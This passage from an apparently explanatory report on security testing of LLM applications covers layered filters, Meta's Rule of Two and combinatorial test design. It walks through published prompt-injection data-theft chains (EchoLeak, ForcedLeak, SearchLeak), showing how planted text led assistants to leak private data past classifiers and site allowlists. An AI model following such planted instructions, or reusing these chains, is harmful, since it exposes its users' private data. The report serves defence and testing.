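But filters often make similar mistakes, for example because developers trained them on the same public attacks. Suppose half of each filter's misses lie in a shared blind spot, so that 5% of all attacks get past every filter. If *m* is the miss rate of each filter, *b* is the share of attacks in the blind spot and *n* is the number of filters, and misses outside the blind spot are independent, the joint miss rate is

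*b* + (1 − *b*) × ((*m* − *b*) / (1 − *b*))ⁿ.

| Filters | Joint miss rate if misses are independent | Joint miss rate with a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

With the blind spot, three filters miss about 50 times as many attacks as they would if their misses were independent, and a fourth filter of the same kind would catch almost no additional attacks. A worse control with different weaknesses would help more. For example, adding a control that misses 40% of attacks would lower the joint miss rate from 5% to 2% if its misses were unrelated to those of the filters.

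Testers can't tell from separate test results which column applies. They have to run the same attacks against every filter and count the attacks that more than one filter misses. If two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same attacks. If both miss 50 of the same attacks, that is clear evidence of a shared weakness.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports that a layered defence reduced the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%. The thesis also tests committees of different models that judge a text by majority vote. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable open model alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven. Some of that improvement may come from adding stronger models.

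Maloyan cites the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes more accurate as a committee grows, provided that the members make independent errors and each is right more than half the time. Under attack, the weakest model was wrong in nearly three quarters of cases, so it didn't meet the second condition. A majority vote of seven models this weak, with independent errors, would be wrong about 92% of the time, which is worse than using one of them alone.

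An attacker can also search for the blind spot. If each attempt uses a new, randomly chosen attack, getting past one filter takes 10 attempts on average. Getting past three independent filters would take 1,000, but getting past three with the shared blind spot takes only about 20. Once the attacker finds an attack in the blind spot, he can reuse it. Researchers have repeatedly got past defences that combine several filters.

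Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, doesn't think AI developers can secure their systems the way Victorian engineers built in spare strength when they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. An article in *The Economist* had suggested a similar approach for AI. Willison argues that if an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker will find it. Spare iron protects a bridge against random defects, but attackers look for weaknesses deliberately.

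Even so, imperfect layers are worth having. Many attackers copy a known attack and send it to thousands of people, and a filter that recognises the attack will stop nearly all of the copies. Having to make extra attempts also slows a determined attacker and gives the company more chances to notice him. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend using such filters alongside fixed limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as read-only access or a list of permitted destinations. Fixed limits are easier to check, but they can also fail, as the office assistant's link filter did.

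### Forbidding dangerous combinations

Developers can remove one of the capabilities an attack needs instead of trying to recognise every attack. Willison recommends this as the way to prevent data theft. He thinks external communication is usually the easiest capability to remove, although data can leave by an almost limitless number of routes, including links and images.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to other kinds of harm. Until prompt injection becomes reliably detectable, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

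- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file, so the rule also covers attacks that steal nothing. If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions, or there must be another reliable way to check them.

The request from the first section, to check whether the printer supplier has confirmed Thursday and then tell Maria, needs all three properties. The company can remove any one of them, but doing so makes the assistant less useful.

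| Property removed | Change to the office assistant | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from approved senders | It works only if the supplier is on the list |
| Private data | It can't read the employee's mail or documents | It can't do the task |
| External action | It can mail only approved recipients, or the employee approves each message | It works, perhaps after an extra click |

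Meta gives similar examples. Its hypothetical travel assistant searches the web and has the user's personal details, so it has to ask before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. A research assistant can visit any website, but it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logged-in accounts. An agent can also change its permissions during a session, for example by turning off its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

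How many configurations the rule forbids depends on what counts as each property. Suppose outside mail is the office assistant's only untrustworthy input, document search is its only access to private data, and text can leave through the mail tool or an unfiltered link. The rule then forbids 12 of the 64 configurations without supervision. If the employee's mailbox also counts as private data, it forbids 24. Text can also leave through the marketing address even with the link filter on, which raises the count to 32. An administrator who overlooks that address would wrongly approve eight of those 32.

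Lists of permitted addresses in real products have had the same weakness. Willison mentions that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data to Anthropic's servers, where an attacker with an account could collect it.

Willison praised Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but objected to its diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy input together with the ability to change state. He pointed out that this pair can cause harm even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher there, replied that the private data property also covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without that property can change only things that don't matter for security. His definition makes the rule consistent, but developers now have to decide correctly which systems are sensitive.

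Memory creates another difficulty, because Meta applies the rule to each session separately. The office assistant might read a stranger's email and save a note in one session, then read that note in a later session while it has access to private documents and the mail tool. If the developers treat the note as trustworthy, both sessions appear to follow the rule, although together they include all three properties. To prevent this, the application has to record that the note came from untrustworthy text and treat the note as untrustworthy too.

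Human approval may also be a weak safeguard. Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Anthropic says auto mode, in which automated checks replace many of these requests, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and people may be more careful with their own files than in a paid study, but the result suggests that frequent approval requests are poor protection.

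Anthropic's newer results also challenge the view that developers must remove one of the three capabilities. A company Anthropic hired made 720 attempts in 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Repeated attempts at one scenario reveal little about the others, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attempts. Treating the 72 scenarios as a random sample gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the share of such scenarios that are vulnerable. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could detect an attack in which an apparently ordinary installation step runs a malicious package.

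OpenAI offers an optional, stricter Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests. A malicious instruction can still reach the model and make its answer wrong, but the mode is meant to stop the final step of a data theft. OpenAI's security chief has said that the mode isn't for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful, but that the tradeoff makes sense for people at higher risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

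Other designs keep all the capabilities and check how the agent combines them. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that lists groups of components that might be unsafe together. Before the agent takes an action that involves every component in a group, the monitor checks it. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions and reduced the interaction failure rate to at most 1.27% on each benchmark. A language model helps choose the groups, so the monitor may miss a dangerous combination that the model overlooks.

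Zheng and Yang instead require each action to carry evidence of who authorised it, where its data came from and how other components changed it. In the payment example, the system would reject the attacker's account unless a trusted directory confirmed that it belonged to merchant 9. If the directory was wrong, the payment would still go to the wrong account.

In tests by Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, the complete system allowed no harmful actions in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best of the less complete designs allowed them in 65.6%. The tests are deterministic, so that design probably failed on 21 of the 32 kinds of fault tested. Zheng and Yang chose the kinds of fault and say that the results don't estimate the risk of real attacks.

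## Which real failures needed several elements at once?

Researchers have found leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce products much like the one involving the office assistant's marketing link. In three published cases, an outsider's instructions reached a model that could read company data, and an image request then carried some of that data out.

| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
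| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search |
| Made public | June 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
| How the instructions got in | An email | A public sales form | A web link |
| What the employee did | Asked Copilot a question | Asked the agent about a sales enquiry | Clicked the link |
| How the data got out | Through a Microsoft Teams service | Through an expired web domain | Through Bing |

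The vendors fixed all three before the researchers published the details.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using her email, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send one of them an email, and Copilot's search may then add that email to the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at Aim Security used this to get past four controls and extract private data.

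| Control | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep malicious instructions away from the model | The email seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from replies | The filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
| Content Security Policy | Stop the browser loading images from unapproved sites | An approved Teams service would fetch any address it received |
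| Source references | Show which documents an answer came from | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

After the attack got past the first two controls, the reply contained a link that would send private data to the attacker's server if the employee clicked it. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images without a click. The Content Security Policy, which lists the sites a page may load content from, blocked the request.

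They searched the approved sites for one that would forward the request. A SharePoint service did, but only for employees who had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service forwarded it without that condition. Because the image's address contained the private data, the data left the company as soon as Teams tried to fetch the image.

The employee also had to ask a question that would lead Copilot's search to select the email. The researchers didn't know how that search worked, so they wrote a long email with sections on many office topics, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various subjects. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, but even a low one could be enough against an employee who asks many questions.

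According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. They write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They also mention, less firmly, new options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

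Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral had Microsoft's own test results, so we can only infer what those tests could have caught. A tester might start with an email that openly tells Copilot to include an ordinary link to an outside site, then change parts of the attack.

| Change to the first email | Likely result |
|---|---|
| None | The classifier blocks the email |
| Address a human reader | The link filter removes the link |
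| Write the link in the overlooked way | The classifier blocks the email |
| Use an image instead of a link | The classifier blocks the email |
| Send the request through Teams | The classifier blocks the email |
| Address a human reader and write the link in the overlooked way | Data leaks if the employee clicks |
| Make all four changes | Data leaks without a click |

A tester who changed one thing at a time would get five safe results. The leak that requires a click occurs only when two particular changes are combined. A tester who found that pair would have good reason to keep testing, as the researchers did.

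Testing the controls separately could still have caught part of the problem. The overlooked way of writing a link is an ordinary feature of Markdown, the formatting language in Copilot's replies, so a thorough test of the link filter should have included it. The last step is harder to find with separate tests because the browser correctly refused unapproved sites, and the Teams service was apparently built to fetch outside addresses. Data could escape because Microsoft had approved a site that would contact any other site on request.

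The published attack shows that these steps were enough, but not that all of them were necessary. The Teams address belonged to Microsoft, so the link filter might have allowed an image from that address even if it had been written in the usual way. Repeating the attack with the image written that way and nothing else changed (an ablation) would have shown whether that step was necessary, but Ravia doesn't report doing so.

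### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Salesforce also provides Web-to-Lead, a website form where potential customers can leave their details and a message. Researchers at the security company Noma hid instructions in one such message. When an employee later asked an Agentforce agent about the enquiry, the agent listed other potential customers' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image.

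At least at first, the researchers tested the agent by hand and used its responses to guide them. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, they first confirmed that the agent would answer general questions. An agent confined to sales tasks should have refused, so its answers suggested that it might follow unrelated instructions too. They then chose the form's description field, which accepted 42,000 characters, leaving plenty of room for instructions.

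The Hacker News (2025) quotes Noma, which identified three weaknesses: poor checks on what entered the agent's context, a model that followed instructions too readily, and a way around the Content Security Policy. As in EchoLeak, this policy was supposed to stop the browser from contacting an attacker's server. But a domain on Salesforce's approved list had expired, and SecurityWeek points out that an attacker could have registered it. The browser would then have allowed contact with the attacker's server as if it belonged to Salesforce.

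The failures occurred in sequence: the form accepted the instructions, the agent followed them using its access to customer records, and the browser sent the result to a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. By 8 September, Salesforce had recovered the domain and introduced an enforced list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* relays advice that companies search their existing enquiries for unusual text, because instructions planted before the fix would still be in the customer database, and an agent might read them later. It is unclear whether anyone misused the flaw before Salesforce fixed it.

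The likely test results are again an inference. When Salesforce first approved the domain, a test of the policy would presumably have passed because Salesforce controlled the site. The same browser test would have given the same result after the domain expired, since neither the list of approved domains nor the browser had changed. A routine check of who owned each approved domain would have found the problem without prompting the agent.

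A prompt injection test could also have missed the leak. If the testers had put an ordinary outside address in their instructions, the browser would have blocked the image, and a scorer that checked only for leaked data would have recorded a failed attack. To expose the whole failure, testers needed to put instructions in the form and use an approved address that Salesforce didn't control.

Salesforce's new control is also a list of approved addresses, so it needs the same maintenance. But because it covers the agents' output directly, an attacker now needs both a weak entry on that list and a way to influence the agent.

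### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes the newest of the three cases, an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds emails, meetings and files inside an organisation. The attack started with a link to Microsoft's genuine search page. As with many search engines, the link can contain the words to search for, but Copilot treated those words as instructions. An attacker could therefore write a link that made Copilot find an email and put its title in the address of an image.

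Microsoft's control for dangerous formatting converted any web code in a reply into plain text that the browser would not act on, but only after the model finished writing. Copilot displays a reply while the model is still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the conversion took place.

The remaining obstacle was the Content Security Policy, which blocked unknown sites but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets users search with an image by giving its web address, which Bing's servers then fetch. The image request made Bing's server contact the attacker's address, which contained the subject line of the employee's email. A subject line can be enough to do serious damage, because companies often put security codes in it.

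Varonis had found the first weakness earlier in the consumer version of Copilot. Its researchers tried the technique on the enterprise version and were surprised that it still worked. They argue that each of the three weaknesses was necessary:

- If Copilot had not treated the link's text as instructions, the attacker couldn't have put web code in the reply.
- If the browser had waited for the finished reply, the conversion would have made the code harmless.
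- If the policy had not approved Bing, the browser would have blocked the request.

On this account, fixing any one weakness would have stopped the attack. The three weaknesses can be present or absent in eight combinations, and only the combination with all three leaks data.

Some plausible tests would have missed the leak. A tester who read the finished replies, or an automated scorer that read the saved conversation, would have found only harmless text. They needed to record the browser's network requests while the reply was appearing to see the leak. A test of the policy with an unknown site would have passed. The ownership check that would have caught ForcedLeak would also have passed, because Microsoft still owned Bing.

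A more useful test would be to try to make every approved site fetch an address that the testers control, and check whether a request arrives. This needs no language model, but it tests two elements together, because Bing's image search is dangerous to Copilot only if Copilot's policy allows Bing.

Microsoft had some warning, because the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in his account of EchoLeak included Bing a year before Varonis described this attack. After EchoLeak, Microsoft evidently left in place at least one other approved service that would fetch a web address supplied by an outsider.

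Microsoft states in its advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) that it has fully mitigated the flaw, and lists it as not exploited. It doesn't explain what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixed one weakness or all three. An attacker could combine any that remain with a new weakness.

### Microsoft's own tests

Microsoft's AI Red Team has also built attacks from several steps. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers first used prompt injections in languages with relatively little training text and uncovered internal Python functions in the application's code. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the application generate a script that ran those functions. Executing the script sent private user data out of the system.

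The testers wrote the injections by hand. Software that judged each reply separately might have missed the danger, because the testers used the first step to learn what the script in the second step should do. The combination to test was a model that reveals internal functions, an indirect injection that can make the model write code, and a system that runs the code with access to private data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the product, list its controls or explain how its developers fixed it. The operation is good evidence that a chain of steps can reach private data, but weaker evidence that every step was necessary. A tester might, for example, have guessed the functions' names.

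By contrast, the failure in the video-processing application described in the first section did not require a model to follow an instruction. The testers began by scanning the services the application used, but comparing the installed version of FFmpeg with a public list of known flaws would probably have revealed the fault before anyone attempted an attack.

The flaw was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker chooses. Varonis uses the same term for Bing's part in SearchLeak. The video application's developers could remove their flaw by updating a library, but Bing was fetching pictures as intended, so Microsoft couldn't remove that ability without removing a feature.

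Even the video case involved more than one condition, because isolating the component from the network might have blocked the attack without the update. But almost any failure needs several elements if the network connection counts as one. A more useful question for choosing tests is whether examining one element alone would reveal a fault. Examining the old library would reveal one, but Bing's image search would work normally when tested alone.

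### How common are these failures?

Individual cases can't show how often failures need several elements. The best available count comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), which studied security advisories on GitHub, a website where developers share code. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw in a software package and the versions it affects.

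The researchers searched advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" (a popular toolkit for building LLM applications). They found 295 advisories covering 133 packages. They read the packages' documentation and excluded 33 packages, with 35 advisories, that had little to do with LLMs. They drew 100 of the remaining 260 advisories at random.

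Two researchers independently labelled each of the 100 advisories using a list of ten risks to LLM applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. An advisory could receive several labels. Before the researchers discussed their differences, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Advisories, of 100 |
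|---|---|
| Supply chain: flawed models, data, tools or other components from outside | 44 |
| Excessive agency: too much autonomy or access for the model | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption: use that exhausts resources or money | 17 |
| Improper output handling: using a model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
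| Weaknesses in how the software stores and searches text as numbers | 1 |

Of the 100 advisories, 63 had one label and 37 had more than one. The most common pair was supply chain and excessive agency, which appeared in 12 advisories. Shifat and colleagues conclude that the main risks in their data come more often from interactions between components than from within models alone.

That conclusion is plausible, but the choice of data favors it. GitHub's advisories describe flaws in software packages, and most of a package is ordinary code around a model. If a model too readily follows instructions in a stranger's email, there may be no package version to fix, and so no advisory. Problems inside models would therefore be rare in this collection even if they were common in real products.

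Several labels can describe the same fault in different ways, so the 37 advisories with more than one label are not necessarily interaction failures either. In one of the study's examples, an attacker's prompt influences the input to a tool, nothing checks that input, and the tool passes it to software that can run commands. The advisory fits the labels prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. But a tester might find the flaw immediately by sending malicious input directly to the tool, without a model.

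Seven advisories combine those three labels, which is the closest match in the study to the chains in Copilot and Agentforce. The sample of 100 is small, so the true share among such advisories could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. For advisories with more than one label, the range is 28% to 47%. Neither figure measures how many flaws appear only when elements are combined. Researchers would have to reproduce each flaw and test its elements separately to find out.

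The study could also undercount interaction failures. An advisory names an affected package, so when two packages are safe separately but dangerous together, developers may disagree about which one should have the advisory, or may publish none. The keyword search also misses advisories that never mention an LLM. The study covers open-source packages, so it excludes products that run on a vendor's own servers, such as Copilot and Agentforce.

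Official records of flaws in hosted products are little help in counting failures that needed several elements at once. Each record gives the flaw one or more codes from a standard list of software weaknesses. The EchoLeak record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has only one code, for injection, and Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak has only one, for command injection. Anyone who counted weaknesses from these records would treat each chain as one ordinary fault. Shifat and colleagues found the same limitation in GitHub's records, where the most common codes among the 295 advisories were for familiar problems such as running an attacker's text as code.

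Severity scores don't reliably identify chains either. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because only Microsoft counted effects beyond the vulnerable component. But Microsoft counted no such effects for SearchLeak and scored it at only 6.5, although that attack also used Copilot to reach an employee's mail and sent the data out through another Microsoft service. SearchLeak's score was also lower because the attack required a click.

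Published cases probably make long chains look more common than they are. Aim Security and Varonis both use their reports to promote the security products they sell, and a report of a named attack on a famous product attracts more customers than a report of an outdated library. Claims of novelty deserve some caution for the same reason. Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind, while Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products.

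An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose testers find 100 flaws, of which 10 need several elements and 90 need only one. If they publish half of the first group and 2% of the second, readers will see 5 multi-element flaws and about 2 single-element flaws. Multi-element flaws would then make up nearly three quarters of the published cases but only a tenth of the flaws found.

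Publicity also affects which chains researchers look for. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SearchLeak all stole data through an image request to an approved site, perhaps partly because each success encouraged other researchers to try something similar. Researchers watching for stolen data might miss a chain that made an agent pay the wrong supplier or delete a record.

On the other hand, flaws that need several elements are harder to find. A scanner can check thousands of packages for outdated libraries in a day, but Aim Security's researchers had to work through several controls and a long list of approved sites to complete one attack. Flaws that need several elements may therefore be underrepresented among those that testers have found.

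## How can testers search combinations without trying them all?

The flaws in Copilot and Agentforce leaked data only under particular combinations of conditions, and testers don't know in advance which combinations are dangerous. Trying them all is expensive. The office assistant's six switches give 64 configurations, so the earlier grid of 360,000 calls would grow to

64 × 360,000 = 23,040,000.

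Each extra switch doubles the number. With ten switches, the same grid would take more than 368 million calls.

### Every pair in six configurations

Testers can avoid most of these calls by requiring only that each small combination appear in some test. A set of tests has t-way coverage if every combination of states of any *t* elements occurs in at least one test. A table of tests with this property is called a covering array, and testing with *t* = 2 is called pairwise testing.

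The office assistant's switches form 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of states, for a total of 60. Six configurations include all 60.

| Configuration | A: outside mail | B: document search | C: link filter | D: image display | E: memory | F: mail tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | On | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | On | On | Off | Off | Off |
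| 4 | On | Off | Off | On | On | Off |
| 5 | Off | On | Off | On | Off | On |
| 6 | Off | Off | On | Off | On | On |

For example, A and F are both off in configuration 1 and both on in configuration 2. A is on without F in configuration 3, and F is on without A in configuration 5. The method needs few configurations because each one tests 15 pairs at once. Running the grid on all six configurations takes 2,160,000 calls, less than a tenth of the number needed to test every combination.

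Pairwise testing can miss a leak that needs three switches in particular states. Suppose private text escapes only when A and B are on and C is off. A and B are on together in configurations 2 and 3, but C is also on in both, so neither leaks. The six configurations include 112 of the 160 possible ways to choose three switches and set each one on or off. Twelve suitable configurations would include all 160 and take 4,320,000 calls.

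The savings grow with the size of the system. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide published by NIST, give the example of a control panel with 34 on/off switches. It has about 17 billion settings, but 33 tests cover every combination of three switches and 85 cover every combination of four. For *n* factors with *v* values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

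*v*ᵗ log *n*.

Adding values to a factor therefore increases the number of tests much more than adding factors does. If the office assistant's administrator could also choose among eight models, pairing every model with both states of one switch would already take 16 configurations. Kuhn and colleagues advise testers to use no more than eight to ten values per factor.

A company can also measure the coverage of its existing tests. NIST did this for a spacecraft system with 82 variables, using tests that were not designed as a covering array. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every combination of values.

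### How many factors do ordinary software faults need?

Pairwise testing makes sense if most failures depend on only one or two factors. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing every altitude setting and every flow separately could miss this fault, but testing all pairs would find it.

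Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compile data on how many factors it took to cause each fault in six kinds of conventional software. Kuhn and various colleagues studied five of them, and K. Z. Bell studied the sixth, network security, for a doctoral dissertation. The table gives the percentage of faults that needed at most the stated number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
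|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise testing would have caught 97% of the medical device faults but only 53% of those in the collision avoidance software. No fault needed more than six factors to trigger it. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei therefore suggest starting with pairs and moving to larger combinations until a round of tests finds no failures, then perhaps trying combinations one factor larger.

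The data have several weaknesses, some of which Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. The medical figures come from 15 years of US recalls, but only 109 of 342 recall records contained enough detail to count the factors. Some browser and server reports didn't make clear whether a condition was necessary. The researchers assumed it was, so they may have overcounted the factors. The NASA figures come from 329 error reports made during development and integration testing. In the collision avoidance study, researchers had planted the faults.

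The guide also includes a larger set of data on 3,045 security flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. One factor was enough to trigger 93% of them, and two were enough for 99%. The data cover only reported flaws, so the figures may leave out complicated ones that nobody has noticed.

### Why these figures may not apply to language models

The medical device presumably failed every time its altitude and flow had the wrong values, so a single test would have exposed the fault. An LLM application, however, may leak in only 1% of runs with the same configuration. A and F are both on only in configuration 2. The grid tries each combination of prompt and settings there ten times, which would probably miss a leak that rare. Stopping after a round without failures is also risky, because the tester may have been unlucky or used weak attacks.

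Covering arrays also need a short list of values for each factor. In conventional software, testers divide a large range into classes and assume every value in a class has the same effect. This is often reasonable for the amount someone withdraws from a cash machine, but much less so for emails, since two business notices that make the same request in different words can have opposite results. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies combinatorial testing to models that answer questions about images, points out that the coverage guarantee depends on how testers define the factors. If every version of a text counts as a separate value of one factor, pairwise coverage of texts and images requires testing every text with every image. If testers instead treat the kind of change and its strength as separate factors, they can run fewer tests but get a weaker guarantee.

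Attack techniques are also hard to put into an array because an email that combined dozens of persuasion and disguise techniques would make little sense. Damianakis and Psounis report that a typical hand-collected injection combines three techniques, although AutoPI used one sub-technique at a time. Their 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs. If each sub-technique were treated as an on/off switch, eleven configurations would cover every pair, but only by turning on dozens of switches at once. If each email used three, covering the pairs would take at least 2,882 emails per task.

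Few faults in the NIST results involved many variables, probably because most of the conditions that decide which instructions a program runs next depend on only one or two. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei looked at 7,685 such conditions in avionics software and found that about 74% depended on one variable and 94% on no more than two. This explanation doesn't apply inside a language model either, because the model calculates its next token from the whole context instead of following a few conditions that a programmer wrote. It still applies to the ordinary software around the model, such as link filters and permission checks.

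The same messages can also have different effects in a different order. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that testing combinations may be less effective for software that depends on the order of events.

Finally, the percentages count faults, but an attacker needs only one. He can also choose the wording and timing of an attack to produce a combination that would almost never occur by accident. A stranger can't turn on the office assistant's mail tool, but if many companies use the product, he can look for one that has turned it on.

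### Combinatorial tests of language models

Little published work applies covering arrays to LLM applications or agents. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025) used a related method to reorder the answers to multiple-choice questions, and found many cases in which the order affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness. SBA Research's *KomMKonLLM* is an open-source project that tests whether models respond consistently. Both test models without the filters, tools and permissions of a full application. NIST and Virginia Tech also have a project on combinatorial testing of AI systems, but the recent papers NIST (2024) lists cover machine learning and autonomous systems in general.

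The closest work on prompt injection measures the coverage of existing attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes each attack by nine properties with two values each. The properties include whether the user can see the injected text, whether the attacker splits the instructions across several inputs, whether the instructions take effect only under a stated condition, and whether they change the agent's memory. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 144 combinations.

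Nine public benchmarks together left 19 of the 144 combinations untested. Fifteen of those 19 were among the 36 combinations made up only of less common properties, such as an attack that is both split across inputs and conditional. One benchmark has 208,095 attacks, but they come from only four scenarios.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether filling a gap would reveal new failures. They took 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office tasks, all of which failed against GPT-5.6-Luna. A second model rewrote them so that each attack was conditional, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed the content of the agent's work without adding an action. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that the original set made the model look more resistant to attack than it was. It doesn't show that the three properties had to occur together, because the rewriting changed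 all three at once, along with the wording. Testing all eight combinations of the properties, with several wordings of each, would help separate these effects.

Some other coverage measures don't measure combinations. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, calculates coverage separately for five dimensions, including tools and models, and then combines the scores. A set of tests could therefore get the maximum score for both tools and models without running every tool on every model.

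### Working back from the worst outcome

A covering array treats every combination as equally important, but testers usually know which outcomes would do the most damage. They can start with one of those outcomes and work out what must be true for it to happen.

For the office assistant, the worst outcome might be that a private document reaches a stranger. That requires all three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. If outside mail is the only way in, document search is the only access to private data, and text can leave through the mail tool or an unfiltered link, the dangerous configurations are those with

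A on, B on, and (F on or C off).

These are the same 12 configurations that Meta's rule forbids under those assumptions. The condition also gives two minimal combinations to test, which are A, B and F on, and A and B on with C off. Configuration 2 of the covering array includes the first. The tester can cover the second by adding a seventh configuration with A, B and D on and the rest off. Turning on D also shows whether an image can send the data out without a click. The seven configurations take 2,520,000 calls, while covering every three-switch setting would require twelve configurations.

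This reasoning depends on how well the tester knows the application. The condition above leaves out the marketing address from the earlier example, which lets text escape even when the link filter is on. A tester relying on that condition would wrongly treat four configurations as safe. The covering array includes one of them, configuration 3, but the tests would reveal the leak only if an attack used that address. An array is still useful alongside this analysis because it includes some combinations that nobody suspected.

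### Tracing text from a stranger to an action

Testers can also work forwards by listing every place where an outsider can put text, then following that text through each component that copies, stores or acts on it.

| Where the text enters | Path through the office assistant | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Context, tool call | The assistant sends mail to the stranger |
| Email | Context, reply | The employee sees a link that carries private data |
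| Email | Context, memory, context of a later session, tool call | The assistant sends mail days later |
| Saved attachment | Document search, context, tool call | The assistant sends mail even though outside mail is off |

The saved attachment is easy to overlook. Switching A off keeps new outside mail out of the context, but document search can still find a stranger's file that an employee may have saved months ago. Configuration 5, with B and F on and A off, has the right settings for this attack. A tester who plants attacks only in emails would find nothing in that configuration, so testers have to vary where the attack enters as well as the configuration.

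Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe LLM vulnerabilities as failures of information flow, provenance (the record of where data came from), privilege and state. A tester can therefore ask, at each step in a path, what text moves, whether the application still has a record of who wrote it, whose permissions the next component uses, and what remains after the session.

To check these paths in the running application, the tester can put a different invented code in each private folder, then search for the codes in outgoing mail, web requests and saved notes. If the code from the contracts folder appears in a web request, the tester knows what leaked and how it left. An exact search will miss a code that the model has translated, split or encoded, so someone should also examine any outgoing message that the employee didn't ask for.

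Tracing is less precise inside the model because any part of the context may influence any part of the output. The application therefore can't reliably tell which source led to which sentence. The cautious approach is to treat everything the model writes after reading a stranger's text as untrustworthy, including its notes and tool calls.

### Changing the order of events

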